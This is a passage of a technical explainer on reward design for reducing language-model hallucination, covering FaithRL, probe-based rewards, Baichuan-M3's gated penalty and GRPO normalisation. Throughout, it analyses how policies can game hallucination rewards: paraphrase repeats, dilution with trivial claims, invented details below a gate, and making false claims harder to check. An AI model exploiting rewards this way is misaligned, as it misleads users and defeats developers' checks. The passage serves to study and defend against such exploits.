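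To stop this, Nie and colleagues subtract what they call an information-gain penalty. An embedding model finds the earlier sentence most similar to the current one. If their similarity exceeds 0.9 and HHEM-2.1 has accepted the current sentence, it counts as a repeat of the earlier one. Its reward becomes

max(0, 1 − 0.2L),

where L is the number of repeats of that earlier sentence so far, including the current one. The first repeat earns 0.8, the second 0.6, and the fifth and all later ones nothing.

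Despite the penalty, the formula can reward repetitive or irrelevant sentences. If each paraphrase is closest to the one just before it, the count never exceeds 1 and every repeat earns 0.8. A true sentence about an irrelevant subject earns the full reward the first time. Since the reward for a repeat never falls below 0, it is above average in any group whose mean is negative. In the library group, even a fifth repeat would have an advantage of about +0.17, so training would reinforce it.

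FaithRL also penalises repeated word sequences and uses resampling. When HHEM-2.1 rejects a sentence, the policy goes back to just before it and writes a new continuation. The two rollouts share their beginning, so any difference in reward must come from what follows. If the original earns −1 and the new one +1, the rewards for the shared part average to 0 and the update favours the new ending.

These are the averages over the five datasets when one part of the method is removed at a time, for the model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. "Supported" is the share of answers that Qwen3-32B classified as faithful to the passages, and accuracy is word overlap with the reference answer.

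| Version | Supported | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 66.2% | 44.9 |
| Full method | 79.8% | 62.3 |
| Without the information-gain penalty | 77.9% | 61.1 |
| Without the repetition penalty | 74.1% | 54.7 |
| Without resampling | 67.2% | 54.3 |

The information-gain penalty contributes 1 to 2 points, not much more than the variation between runs. Resampling matters far more, since without it answers were barely better supported than before training, even with the sentence rewards and both penalties. Nie and colleagues didn't test a version without the sentence rewards, so how much those rewards contribute is unknown.

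Here is how the full method compares with correctness-only training and FSPO. Each cell gives the supported share and then accuracy:

| Model | Untrained | Correctness only | FSPO | FaithRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 66.2 / 44.9 | 77.3 / 38.7 | 69.5 / 54.2 | 79.8 / 62.3 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 81.3 / 60.2 | 80.0 / 63.7 | 81.7 / 61.5 | 83.5 / 65.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 90.1 / 69.3 | 81.8 / 69.9 | 90.2 / 69.5 | 91.5 / 73.7 |

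Nie and colleagues report average gains over the best competing method of 7.29% in accuracy and 1.73% in faithfulness. These appear to be relative figures, since the differences in their results are about 4 points and 1 point. The reasoning improved more clearly. On the news questions, the share of unsupported sentences in correctly answered rollouts fell from 21% to 7.5% for the first model and from 8.3% to 5.4% for Qwen3-1.7B. Qwen3-32B judged whether the sentences were supported, so the policy had not simply learned to satisfy HHEM-2.1.

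The choice of detector still matters. When Nie and colleagues replaced HHEM-2.1 with Qwen3-8B during training, Qwen3-1.7B ended with 83.4% of its answers supported, below its level before training. HHEM-2.1 also makes mistakes, with a precision of 86% and a recall of 83% against human labels for 200 responses. If those figures refer to unsupported sentences, about one in seven of the sentences it rejects is actually supported.

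### Reading a reward from the model's activations

A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property of a text from a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally for each token. Unlike the two methods above, it doesn't need passages to check against. Probes can detect signs of error that the model doesn't express in words. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of neural networks, used probes to train Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open model from Google.

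They first had Gemma write about 84,000 long answers on subjects such as medicine, law and history. About 77,000 remained after technical errors during checking. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger Google model, extracted some 5 million checkable claims from these and looked each one up on the web twice. It found 65% supported and 23% unsupported, and the rest lacked enough information or got conflicting verdicts. They used this data to train one probe to find claims in a text and another to predict which claims are unsupported.

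The reward does not come from these two probes. When they flag a claim, the policy gets a separate prompt asking it to maintain the claim, correct it or retract it. If the claim is that the library holds 40,000 books, it might give another number or say that it doesn't know how many there are. Two more probes, trained on about 630,000 attempts that Gemini had graded, estimate the probability that a correction or retraction dealt with the error. The rewards are:

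- −0.2 for unreadable or badly formatted text
- 0 for maintaining the claim, or for a reply that is too vague
- the probe's probability, kept between 0.1 and 0.95, for a correction, with a cap of 0.65 if it isn't specific enough
- 0.65 times the probe's probability, after an adjustment, for a retraction

The adjustment rises or falls during training to keep retractions at about 40% of the total. If the adjustment is zero and a retraction has a 90% chance of success, retracting earns 0.585, so the policy should attempt a specific correction only if it has more than a 58.5% chance of success. A reward for abstaining creates a similar threshold, below which the policy should admit ignorance rather than commit to an answer.

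### Where the 58% comes from

Prasad and colleagues report that their system reduced hallucinations by 58% from a baseline of 17.5 unsupported claims per answer, as judged by Gemini. The trained policy alone made 10% fewer unsupported claims. Inserting its corrections into the answer as it wrote led to fewer unsupported claims in the text that followed, which removed another 35% of the baseline. The corrections and retractions themselves resolved a further 13%, after subtracting the true claims they spoiled.

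The trained model by itself achieves the 10%. The full figure requires running the probes on every answer and sampling 32 possible replies to each flagged claim. Reinforcement learning accounts for only part of the full figure, because the untrained model with the same probes and inserted corrections already achieved about 31%. Supervised training on the probes' data raised that to 39%.

Training raised the share of real errors that the policy properly corrected or retracted from 17% to 52%, with one sample per flagged claim. When Prasad and colleagues sampled 256 replies from the untrained model for each error, using the probes to select a reply resolved 34% of errors, compared with 22% using Gemma's own written ratings. In an earlier version of the project, training on Gemma's ratings made the policy hallucinate more.

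### Checks for exploitation

Optimising a policy against a detector can make the detector less reliable, because training rewards any text the detector wrongly accepts. Prasad and colleagues tried to limit this by running the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model, so the policy could not raise its score by changing its own activations.

Several checks suggest that the improvement was real. Gemini's grades, based on web searches, improved along with the probes' scores. The trained policy made 63.4 claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training, so making fewer claims does not explain the improvement. In a blind comparison of about 1,000 pairs of answers, Gemini rated the trained policy's answer better 50.9% of the time. Scores on standard benchmarks hardly changed, apart from a two-point drop on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The researchers also checked over 500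 claims and grades by hand.

However, Gemini supplied both the training labels and the final grades, so any error it makes consistently would not show up in the results. The blind comparison also left out the inserted corrections, where the side effects appear.

Maintaining a claim always earns 0, even if the claim is true and the probe was wrong to flag it, so training led the policy to abandon true claims more often. It maintained these wrongly flagged claims a little over a third of the time before training and almost never afterwards, when it altered or withdrew about one true claim per answer. The 58% already accounts for this damage, but rewarding the policy for maintaining true claims might have prevented some of it. This would require a signal that detects when the first probe is wrong.

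In about 3% of answers, the corrections made the text incoherent. For example, when asked about *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, a real Supreme Court case, the policy first corrected a detail and later wrote that it knew of no such case. It then kept discussing the case and retracting what it had just written.

### Cost and coverage

Prasad and colleagues estimate that the probes cost $3,818 to run over the first 300 training steps. Gemini with web search would have cost at least $344,064 for the same 9.8 million rewards, about 90 times as much. That comparison leaves out the cost of labeling the probes' training data. Checking the claims and grading the attempts for those labels would have cost roughly $58,000, at the same price of $35 per thousand searches and with one search per request. With the labels included, the probes still cost less than a fifth as much as Gemini, and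 later training runs on the same model could reuse them.

Checking sentences against passages that come with the question also takes little time. In FaithRL, HHEM-2.1 took 13% to 16% of the training time. Finding evidence takes longer, and a probe avoids that step during training by using information the model already represents.

This also limits what a probe can catch. On answers with inserted corrections, 85% of the claims that Prasad and colleagues' probes flagged were unsupported, but the probes found only 56% of all unsupported claims. Misconceptions that the model has learned as firmly as facts are probably among the hardest errors for probes to detect. A search can expose them if a reliable source covers the subject. The same search works for any policy, while a probe must be trained for each model whose activations it reads.

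Prasad and colleagues suggest scoring every case with a probe and using a verifier, which takes more compute, to check the cases where the probe is unsure. This would catch errors near the probe's threshold, but not those the probe confidently accepts.

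## Combining a hallucination penalty with the task reward

A model that only avoids false statements is of little use, so designers usually combine a hallucination score with a task reward that measures how helpful or correct an answer is. The formula for combining them determines how much usefulness the policy should give up to avoid an error. GRPO's division by the standard deviation can change this tradeoff from one prompt to the next.

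### Five ways to join two scores

Suppose the task reward T, between 0 and 1, measures how well an answer meets a list of requirements, and h is the share of its claims that are false. A useful answer makes ten claims, one of them false, and has T = 0.8 and h = 0.1. An empty answer makes no claims, so h is 0 by convention, and it has T = 0.2 because it meets the requirements to avoid certain mistakes.

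| Rule | Reward | Useful answer, one error | Empty answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward alone | T | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Weighted sum, α = 1 | T − αh | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Weighted sum, α = 8 | T − αh | 0 | 0.20 |
| Product | T(1 − h) | 0.72 | 0.20 |
| Hard threshold | T if h ≤ 0.05, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Smooth gate | T − g(T)h, where g rises from 0 to 1 around T = 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.20 |
| Changing weight | T − αh, where α rises from 0 to 8 during training | 0.80, falling to 0 | 0.20 |

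Under a weighted sum, the useful answer gets the higher reward as long as α is below 6, because its task score is 0.6 higher and its hallucination penalty, before weighting, is only 0.1 higher. That limit depends on how the designer counts errors. If any answer with an error received the full penalty α, the useful answer would get the higher reward only for α below 0.6.

Multiplying the task reward T by a hallucination penalty factor makes the reduction for false claims proportional to T. If 10% of the claims are false, the reward falls by 0.08 in a useful answer with T = 0.8, but by only 0.02 in an answer with T = 0.2. An answer that achieves nothing gets no reward, even if it contains no errors, but the penalty for false claims is smallest in the least useful answers.

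The hard threshold makes the reward jump at the 5% limit. An answer with one false claim in ten fails and an answer with one in twenty passes, so the policy can recover the full 0.80 by adding ten trivial true claims. Once an answer has failed, further false claims add no penalty.

A weight that changes during training depends on the training step, not on the answer. In the example, the preferred answer switches when α passes 6. CSR's rising weight on agreement had a similar crossover.

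### The penalty in Baichuan-M3

In *Baichuan-M3*, Dou, Yang and colleagues (2026) use a smooth gate to train a medical model. A language-model judge checks each answer against a list of weighted items, some of which describe faults and have negative weights. The task reward is the sum of the weights of the items the answer meets, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. If the faults carry a fifth of the total weight, ignoring signs, an answer that meets no item earns 0.2, like the empty answer above.

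Their previous model, trained on the task reward alone, tended to add rarer clinical details for small gains once it had met the common items. This raised the risk of hallucination. They therefore added a second verifier, which extracts claims and checks them much as VeriScore does, but against authoritative medical sources. It labels each claim supported, refuted or uncertain. A cache of earlier verdicts avoids about 85% of the searches, but it can give the same verdict to claims that state different doses of a drug.

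The standard way to use these labels is a fixed penalty on the share of hallucinated claims:

R = R_task − α × (hallucinated claims / all claims).

Dou and colleagues name two ways a policy can exploit the penalty. In redundancy-induced dilution, the policy adds correct statements of little value. Adding ten such statements halves the penalty in the example above, from 0.1α to 0.05α, without removing the error. In penalty-induced conservatism, the policy shortens its answers and stops attempting complex reasoning.

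Their first repair changes how they count claims. They group claims that mean the same, keep one from each group, and give it a weight w equal to its highest cosine similarity with any sentence of the answer. The factuality term is then

R_fact = −(total weight of refuted and uncertain claims) / (total weight of all claims),

with a small constant in the denominator, so an answer without claims gets 0, the best possible value.

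Grouping stops the policy from diluting the penalty with paraphrases. The weights are a less convincing defence, because they measure how closely a claim matches a sentence, not how much it matters to the patient. A trivial true claim in a sentence of its own matches that sentence almost perfectly, so it may get more weight than a wrong dose in the middle of a long sentence.

The second repair is the gate:

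R = R_task + g × R_fact, with g = 1 / (1 + exp(−50(R_task − 0.85))).

It switches on mostly between task rewards of 0.75 and 0.95, thresholds that they chose from the distribution of task rewards. The last two columns give the total reward when 5% or 20% of the claims, by weight, are hallucinated:

| Task reward | Gate g | Total, 5% hallucinated | Total, 20% hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.0006 | 0.700 | 0.700 |
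| 0.75 | 0.007 | 0.750 | 0.749 |
| 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.796 | 0.785 |
| 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.825 | 0.750 |
| 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.854 | 0.715 |
| 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.900 | 0.751 |

### Invented claims below the gate

In low-scoring answers, false claims barely reduce the reward. An answer with a task reward of 0.70 and nothing but false claims receives 0.699, more than an entirely accurate answer with a task reward of 0.69. If a made-up detail satisfies one more item on the list, including it therefore raises the reward. Dou and colleagues designed the reward this way so that the model can learn to reason before the penalty interferes. This works for questions on which the model eventually passes the gate. On questions that are too hard for it, the penalty may always remain negligible, and those are presumably the questions on which it has the least knowledge.

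The last column shows a second problem, which is that a better answer can receive a lower total reward. With 20% of claims hallucinated, an answer with a task reward of 0.80 receives more than one with 0.95. The gate's slope reaches 12.5 at its midpoint, so this happens over some range of task rewards whenever the hallucinated share exceeds 1/12.5, or 8%. Removing the false claims would raise the total reward most, but a policy that cannot identify them can also raise it by making the answer less useful.

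The reported results are good all the same. The main test is HealthBench, a set of health conversations, with a separate check of the claims in each answer:

| Model | HealthBench score | Refuted claims | Uncertain claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-High | 63.3 | 2.37% | 2.78% |
| Baichuan-M3 without the factuality term | 66.2 | 4.68% | 3.64% |
| Baichuan-M3 | 65.1 | 2.45% | 2.07% |

Refuted claims fell by 48% and uncertain ones by 43%, while performance dropped by 1.1 points. The evaluation used a more thorough version of the training verifier, so it would not reveal mistakes that both versions make.

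In the ablation, Dou and colleagues trained three models from the same checkpoint. With the task reward alone, the HealthBench score reached about 0.68 while the hallucination rate rose to 0.08. The fixed penalty stopped the rise but severely reduced the HealthBench score. The new reward lowered the hallucination rate to about 0.035 and kept the score near 0.665. Because the new reward both changes how claims are counted and adds the gate, we can't tell from this comparison which change helped. A smaller fixed penalty might also have reduced the score less.

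They also used probes to compare the model's claims with its internal knowledge. After training, 44.9% of refuted claims matched a mistaken internal belief, a higher share than before. They call the remaining errors predominantly honest, which overstates a share below half, but the increase suggests that the model's claims contradicted its internal knowledge less often.

### How normalisation changes the weight

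When every rollout in a group earns the same task reward, any positive weight on the hallucination penalty gives the same GRPO advantages, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose four rollouts all solve the task and earn 1, and one of them loses 0.02 for a small unsupported detail. The rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0.98, with a standard deviation of 0.0087, so the advantages are +0.58 for the first three and −1.73 for the fourth. A penalty of 0.5 would give the same advantages.

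When the task rewards differ, it returns:

| Rewards | Advantages, divided by the standard deviation | Advantages, mean subtracted only |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 0.98 | +0.58, +0.58, +0.58, −1.73 | +0.005, +0.005, +0.005, −0.015 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0.5 | +0.58, +0.58, +0.58, −1.73 | +0.125, +0.125, +0.125, −0.375 |
| 1, 0.98, 0, 0 | +1.02, +0.98, −1.00, −1.00 | +0.505, +0.485, −0.495, −0.495 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | none | none |

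In the third row, the same 0.02 separates the two correct rollouts by only 0.04, compared with 2.31 in the first row. The penalty therefore counts 57 times as much on a question that the policy always solves as on one that it solves half the time. This is sometimes useful, because when all rollouts earn the same task reward, the smaller differences between them are worth training on. But if the designer made the penalty small because the detector is unreliable, the detector's mistakes still have their full effect on these questions.

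The small constant that implementations add to the denominator sets a limit. With three equal rewards and a fourth that is lower by d, the fourth rollout's advantage is

−0.75d / (0.433d + ε).

With ε = 0.0001, a gap of 0.02 still gives an advantage of −1.71, while gaps of 0.0002 and 0.00002 give −0.80 and −0.14. The constant matters only once the standard deviation is about as small as ε. Raising ε to 0.01 would change the advantage for the 0.02 gap to −0.80 and hardly affect groups in which the task rewards differ.

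Dividing rewards by their standard deviation can undo much of the protection in a gate like Baichuan-M3's. Suppose four answers to a prompt each have a task reward of 0.70, and 40% of the claims in one of them are hallucinated. The gate cuts that answer's penalty to about 0.0002, but if the update divides by the standard deviation plus ε = 0.0001, the answer still gets an advantage of −0.85.

Dou and colleagues deliberately use this effect in SPAR, their method for training medical interviews. SPAR multiplies the reward for a dialogue turn by a factor below 1 if the turn breaks a rule, for example by 0.1 for a repeated question and by 0.9 for stiff phrasing. It then subtracts the mean of the group's unpenalised rewards and divides by their standard deviation. As a result, severe faults dominate the training signal early and minor ones later. If a rollout's unpenalised reward equals the group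 mean of 0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.2, stiff phrasing gives an advantage of −0.4 and repetition gives −3.6. Once training has made the rollouts more alike and the standard deviation has fallen to 0.02, stiff phrasing alone gives −4.

SPAR is risky because it can produce very large negative advantages. In ordinary GRPO with groups of four, no advantage can be below −1.73, because a penalty also increases the standard deviation used as the divisor. SPAR leaves penalties out of the standard deviation, so if the unpenalised rewards tie exactly, the divisor is just ε. With ε at 0.0001, the penalty for stiff phrasing gives an advantage of −800, so an implementation needs a separate cap.

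Subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation keeps the weight the designer chose, as the last column of the table shows. Dr. GRPO does this and also removes the division by answer length. However, updates become very small on prompts where the rewards barely differ.

### Overconfidence about chance events

Dividing by the standard deviation does more harm when the outcome depends on chance. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to state the probability of an event and rewarded them with the logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual outcome. This reward is a proper scoring rule, meaning its expected value is highest when the stated probability is the true one.

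Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and a group of two rollouts states 0.7 and 0.9:

| Outcome | Score of 0.7 | Score of 0.9 | Advantage of 0.9, mean subtracted | Advantage of 0.9, divided too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happens (70%) | −0.36 | −0.11 | +0.13 | +1 |
| Does not happen (30%) | −1.20 | −2.30 | −0.55 | −1 |
| Average | −0.61 | −0.76 | −0.08 | +0.40 |

The forecast of 0.9 has the worse average score, but dividing each group's scores by their standard deviation causes the update to make that forecast more likely, when it would otherwise become less likely. The logarithmic score gives a confident wrong forecast a large penalty, but after the division that penalty counts no more than the small advantage the forecast gains when it is right.

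Bereket and Leskovec show that the same bias appears in large groups and reinforces itself. Once the forecasts cluster above 0.5, their scores vary more when the event does not happen. Dividing by the standard deviation of the scores therefore shrinks the updates that would correct overconfidence more than those that encourage it.

They first tested this on simulated data with 20 kinds of event, each with its own random probability, using a minimal model that chose a forecast between 0.01 and 0.99. They then trained Qwen3-4B on results from real experiments to predict whether suppressing a particular gene would strongly affect a particular pattern of activity in cells. RLOO compares each rollout's reward with the mean reward of the others, while PPO compares it with a learned estimate of the expected reward.

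| Method | Simulated: ECE | Simulated: AUROC | Genes: ECE | Genes: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.75 | 0.292 | 0.69 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.036 | 0.72 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.040 | 0.72 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.82 | 0.038 | 0.72 |

On the simulated data, GRPO learned to assign a probability of 0.99 to every event more likely than not and 0.01 to the rest. Accuracy at a 0.5 cut-off was almost the same for all four methods, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed this overconfidence. The gene result shows GRPO after long training. GRPO's validation score began to fall early, and a developer watching it would have stopped sooner and had a less overconfident model.

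They found a similar bias in the advantages for the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, but did not train a model on it. The Brier score is often used as a penalty alongside a correctness reward. Its weight must not exceed that of the correctness reward, or an answer sure to be wrong can earn more reward than an uncertain guess. The correctness of an answer is uncertain to the policy, though not random in the same sense, so the bias could matter there too. *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) also reports that GRPO often makes reasoning models overconfident.

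Another option is to optimise the two terms separately instead of adding them. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* finds that the updates that raise accuracy conflict with those that reduce calibration error. Its method, DCPO, separates the two objectives and reportedly keeps GRPO's accuracy with better calibration than the alternatives.

### Training forecasters on past frequencies

Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026), in *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, used the Brier score to train a 7-billion-parameter model to forecast the winner of American football games from the current state of the game. Rewarding each forecast against the final result failed. They say this was because a single result is a noisy target and because optimising the final number made the model's written reasoning incoherent.

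They replaced the game's result with the share of past games that teams had won from a similar position. If that share is 70%, a forecast c receives a reward of −(c − 0.7)², whatever happens in the current game. The original reward averages −(c − p)² − p(1 − p), where p is the true chance of winning, so both rewards have the same best forecast as long as the past share is accurate. The new target also removes the reversal that Bereket and Leskovec found. With a share of 70%, a forecast of 0.7 now scores higher than 0.9 in every group, and dividing by the standard deviation cannot change that order.

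Two versions of the training were meant to protect the model's reasoning. In one, the model forecast directly. In the other, the updates applied only to the forecast, not to the reasoning before it. The direct version became as well calibrated as the betting market, but a simple table of estimates reached the same Brier score, so the language model did not improve the forecasts. The method also needs many comparable past cases, which exist for football but not for most one-off events.

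Single outcomes can work as a training signal in other settings. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-32B to forecast real events, using a proper scoring rule and the actual outcomes. The model's Brier score improved by 27% and its calibration error halved. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) used about 100,000 true-or-false questions, most of them synthetic, and reports a Brier score of 0.190 for an ensemble of seven runs, compared with 0.25 for always answering 50%. Bereket and Leskovec's calibrated models also learned from single outcomes. Noise in the outcomes averages out over many questions, provided the update does not distort it first.

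### Groups in which every answer is wrong

A question on which every rollout fails gives the policy no signal. In *DEEPO*, Zhuang, Pan and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in a model that takes images and video as well as text. Every rollout was wrong for 12% of the training questions in the lowest tenth by semantic entropy, and for 63% of those in the highest tenth.

When the entropy exceeds a moving threshold, DEEPO gives the policy the opening of a worked solution as a hint, and the policy continues from there. The hint is longer when the entropy is higher, but it never includes the answer or more than half of the reasoning. DEEPO groups the continuation with the eight unaided rollouts. If the continuation succeeds and all eight fail, it gets a reward of 1 and they get 0, so the advantages are +2.83 for the continuation and −0.35 for each failure.

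The hints succeeded in 60% of such groups. Zhuang and colleagues also report that the average advantage of the failed rollouts fell from 0 to −0.212 and the variance of the advantages rose from 0 to 0.6. Both figures follow from the 60% success rate, since 0.6 × 0.35 is 0.21 and normalised advantages have a variance of 1, so they are not further evidence.

The rescue has a drawback for reducing hallucination, because once the hinted continuation succeeds, an "I don't know" among the eight failures gets −0.35, the same as an invented answer.

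The method's second part deals with tokens the policy is very confident about, which get small updates even when the advantage is large. The average squared size of the update, measured at the model's output scores, is τ = 1 − Σπ², where the sum runs over the probabilities of all possible next tokens. τ is 0.5 when two tokens are equally likely and about 0.02 when one has a probability of 0.99. DEEPO multiplies a negative advantage by 1/(τ + 0.05) and a positive one by τ, then rescales the weights so that they average 1. In a failed rollout, a token with a probability of 0.99 therefore gets about eight times the weight of one with a probability of 0.5. The rule also strengthens the updates on harmless words that the policy is confident about, such as articles.

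The first three tests below measure hallucination about images and videos, and VideoMMMU measures reasoning about videos. All figures are averages over four runs of Qwen2.5-VL-7B:

| Training | POPE | VideoHallucer | HallusionBench | VideoMMMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.3 | 52.2 | 64.1 | 43.9 |
| GRPO | 83.7 | 52.0 | 68.6 | 44.7 |
| GRPO with token weights | 84.4 | 54.2 | 68.7 | 44.7 |
| GRPO with hints | 84.7 | 55.2 | 68.2 | 49.3 |
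| Both | 85.8 | 57.6 | 69.7 | 53.3 |

Much of the gain seems to come from the worked solutions themselves. Supervised training on the same solutions followed by GRPO reached 51.2 on VideoMMMU, and giving hints on randomly chosen questions reached 51.4. When the hints came from the policy's own correct rollouts instead, about 71% of the VideoMMMU gain remained. That version cannot help groups in which every rollout is wrong, because they have no correct rollout to use as a hint.

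Zhuang and colleagues note that a gap remains when all eight rollouts give the same wrong answer. The semantic entropy is then 0, so no hint is given. The advantages are also 0, so the token weights have no effect.

### When the verifier is unsure

The verifier may be unsure as well as the policy, for instance when two judges disagree about a claim or the evidence is thin. One response is to discount its reward. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, divides the estimated value μ of an action by a factor that grows with uncertainty:

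J = μ / (1 + λ(ασ_m + βσ_h)).

Here σ_m is the disagreement among several learned estimates of the value, σ_h is the disagreement among annotators, and λ, α and β are weights. With λ = β = 1 and σ_m = 0, an action worth 0.8 keeps its full value when the annotators agree and drops to 0.57 when their ratings have a standard deviation of 0.4. Subtracting the uncertainty instead would give 0.40, and could make other positive values negative.

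Singha tested this with artificial annotators in small grid worlds and on two simulated walking robots, not on language models. In a ten-by-ten grid, the goal gave a reward of 10 and three traps gave a misleading reward. Over the last 100 episodes, a standard learner visited the traps about 4,290 times and Singha's method 274 times, a reduction of 93.6%. The mean reward fell from 166 to 1.2. Singha explains this drop as the intended result of avoiding the traps, but an agent that regularly reached the goal should have received far more than 1.2. The agent seems to have avoided the traps without regularly reaching the goal, much like a language model that avoids hallucinating by answering every question with "I don't know".

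Applying the formula to a hallucination penalty would create another problem, because the discount would shrink the penalty when the verifier is unsure. A false claim that receives a penalty of 1 when the verifier is sure would receive only 0.5 when the ratings have a standard deviation of 1. The policy could then reduce its penalty by making false claims harder to check. Discounting only positive rewards avoids this. If the verifier is equally unsure about every rollout in a group, GRPO cancels the discount when it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

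A calibrated verifier is a simpler solution. If it gives an answer a 60% probability of being correct, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, the expected reward is 0.2. Uncertainty has already lowered the reward, so no further discount is necessary.

*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trains language models with a judge of this kind, after calibrating the judge's confidence on labelled examples. The comparison judge uses the same Qwen model, prompt and calibration procedure, but takes its confidence from the probabilities of the answer letters. The paper evaluates the trained models against reference answers, never with a judge. It also warns against choosing a judge by ECE. If 60% of answers are correct, a judge that gives every answer a confidence of 0.6 has an ECE of 0, but all the answers in a group would get the same reward and the policy would learn nothing.

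Probabilities also give different rewards to answers that should be tied. If four answers are all correct and the judge gives them 0.97, 0.96, 0.97 and 0.95, the advantages after GRPO divides by the standard deviation are +0.90, −0.30, +0.90 and −1.51. The policy then learns to avoid the fourth answer because it scored two percentage points below the highest.
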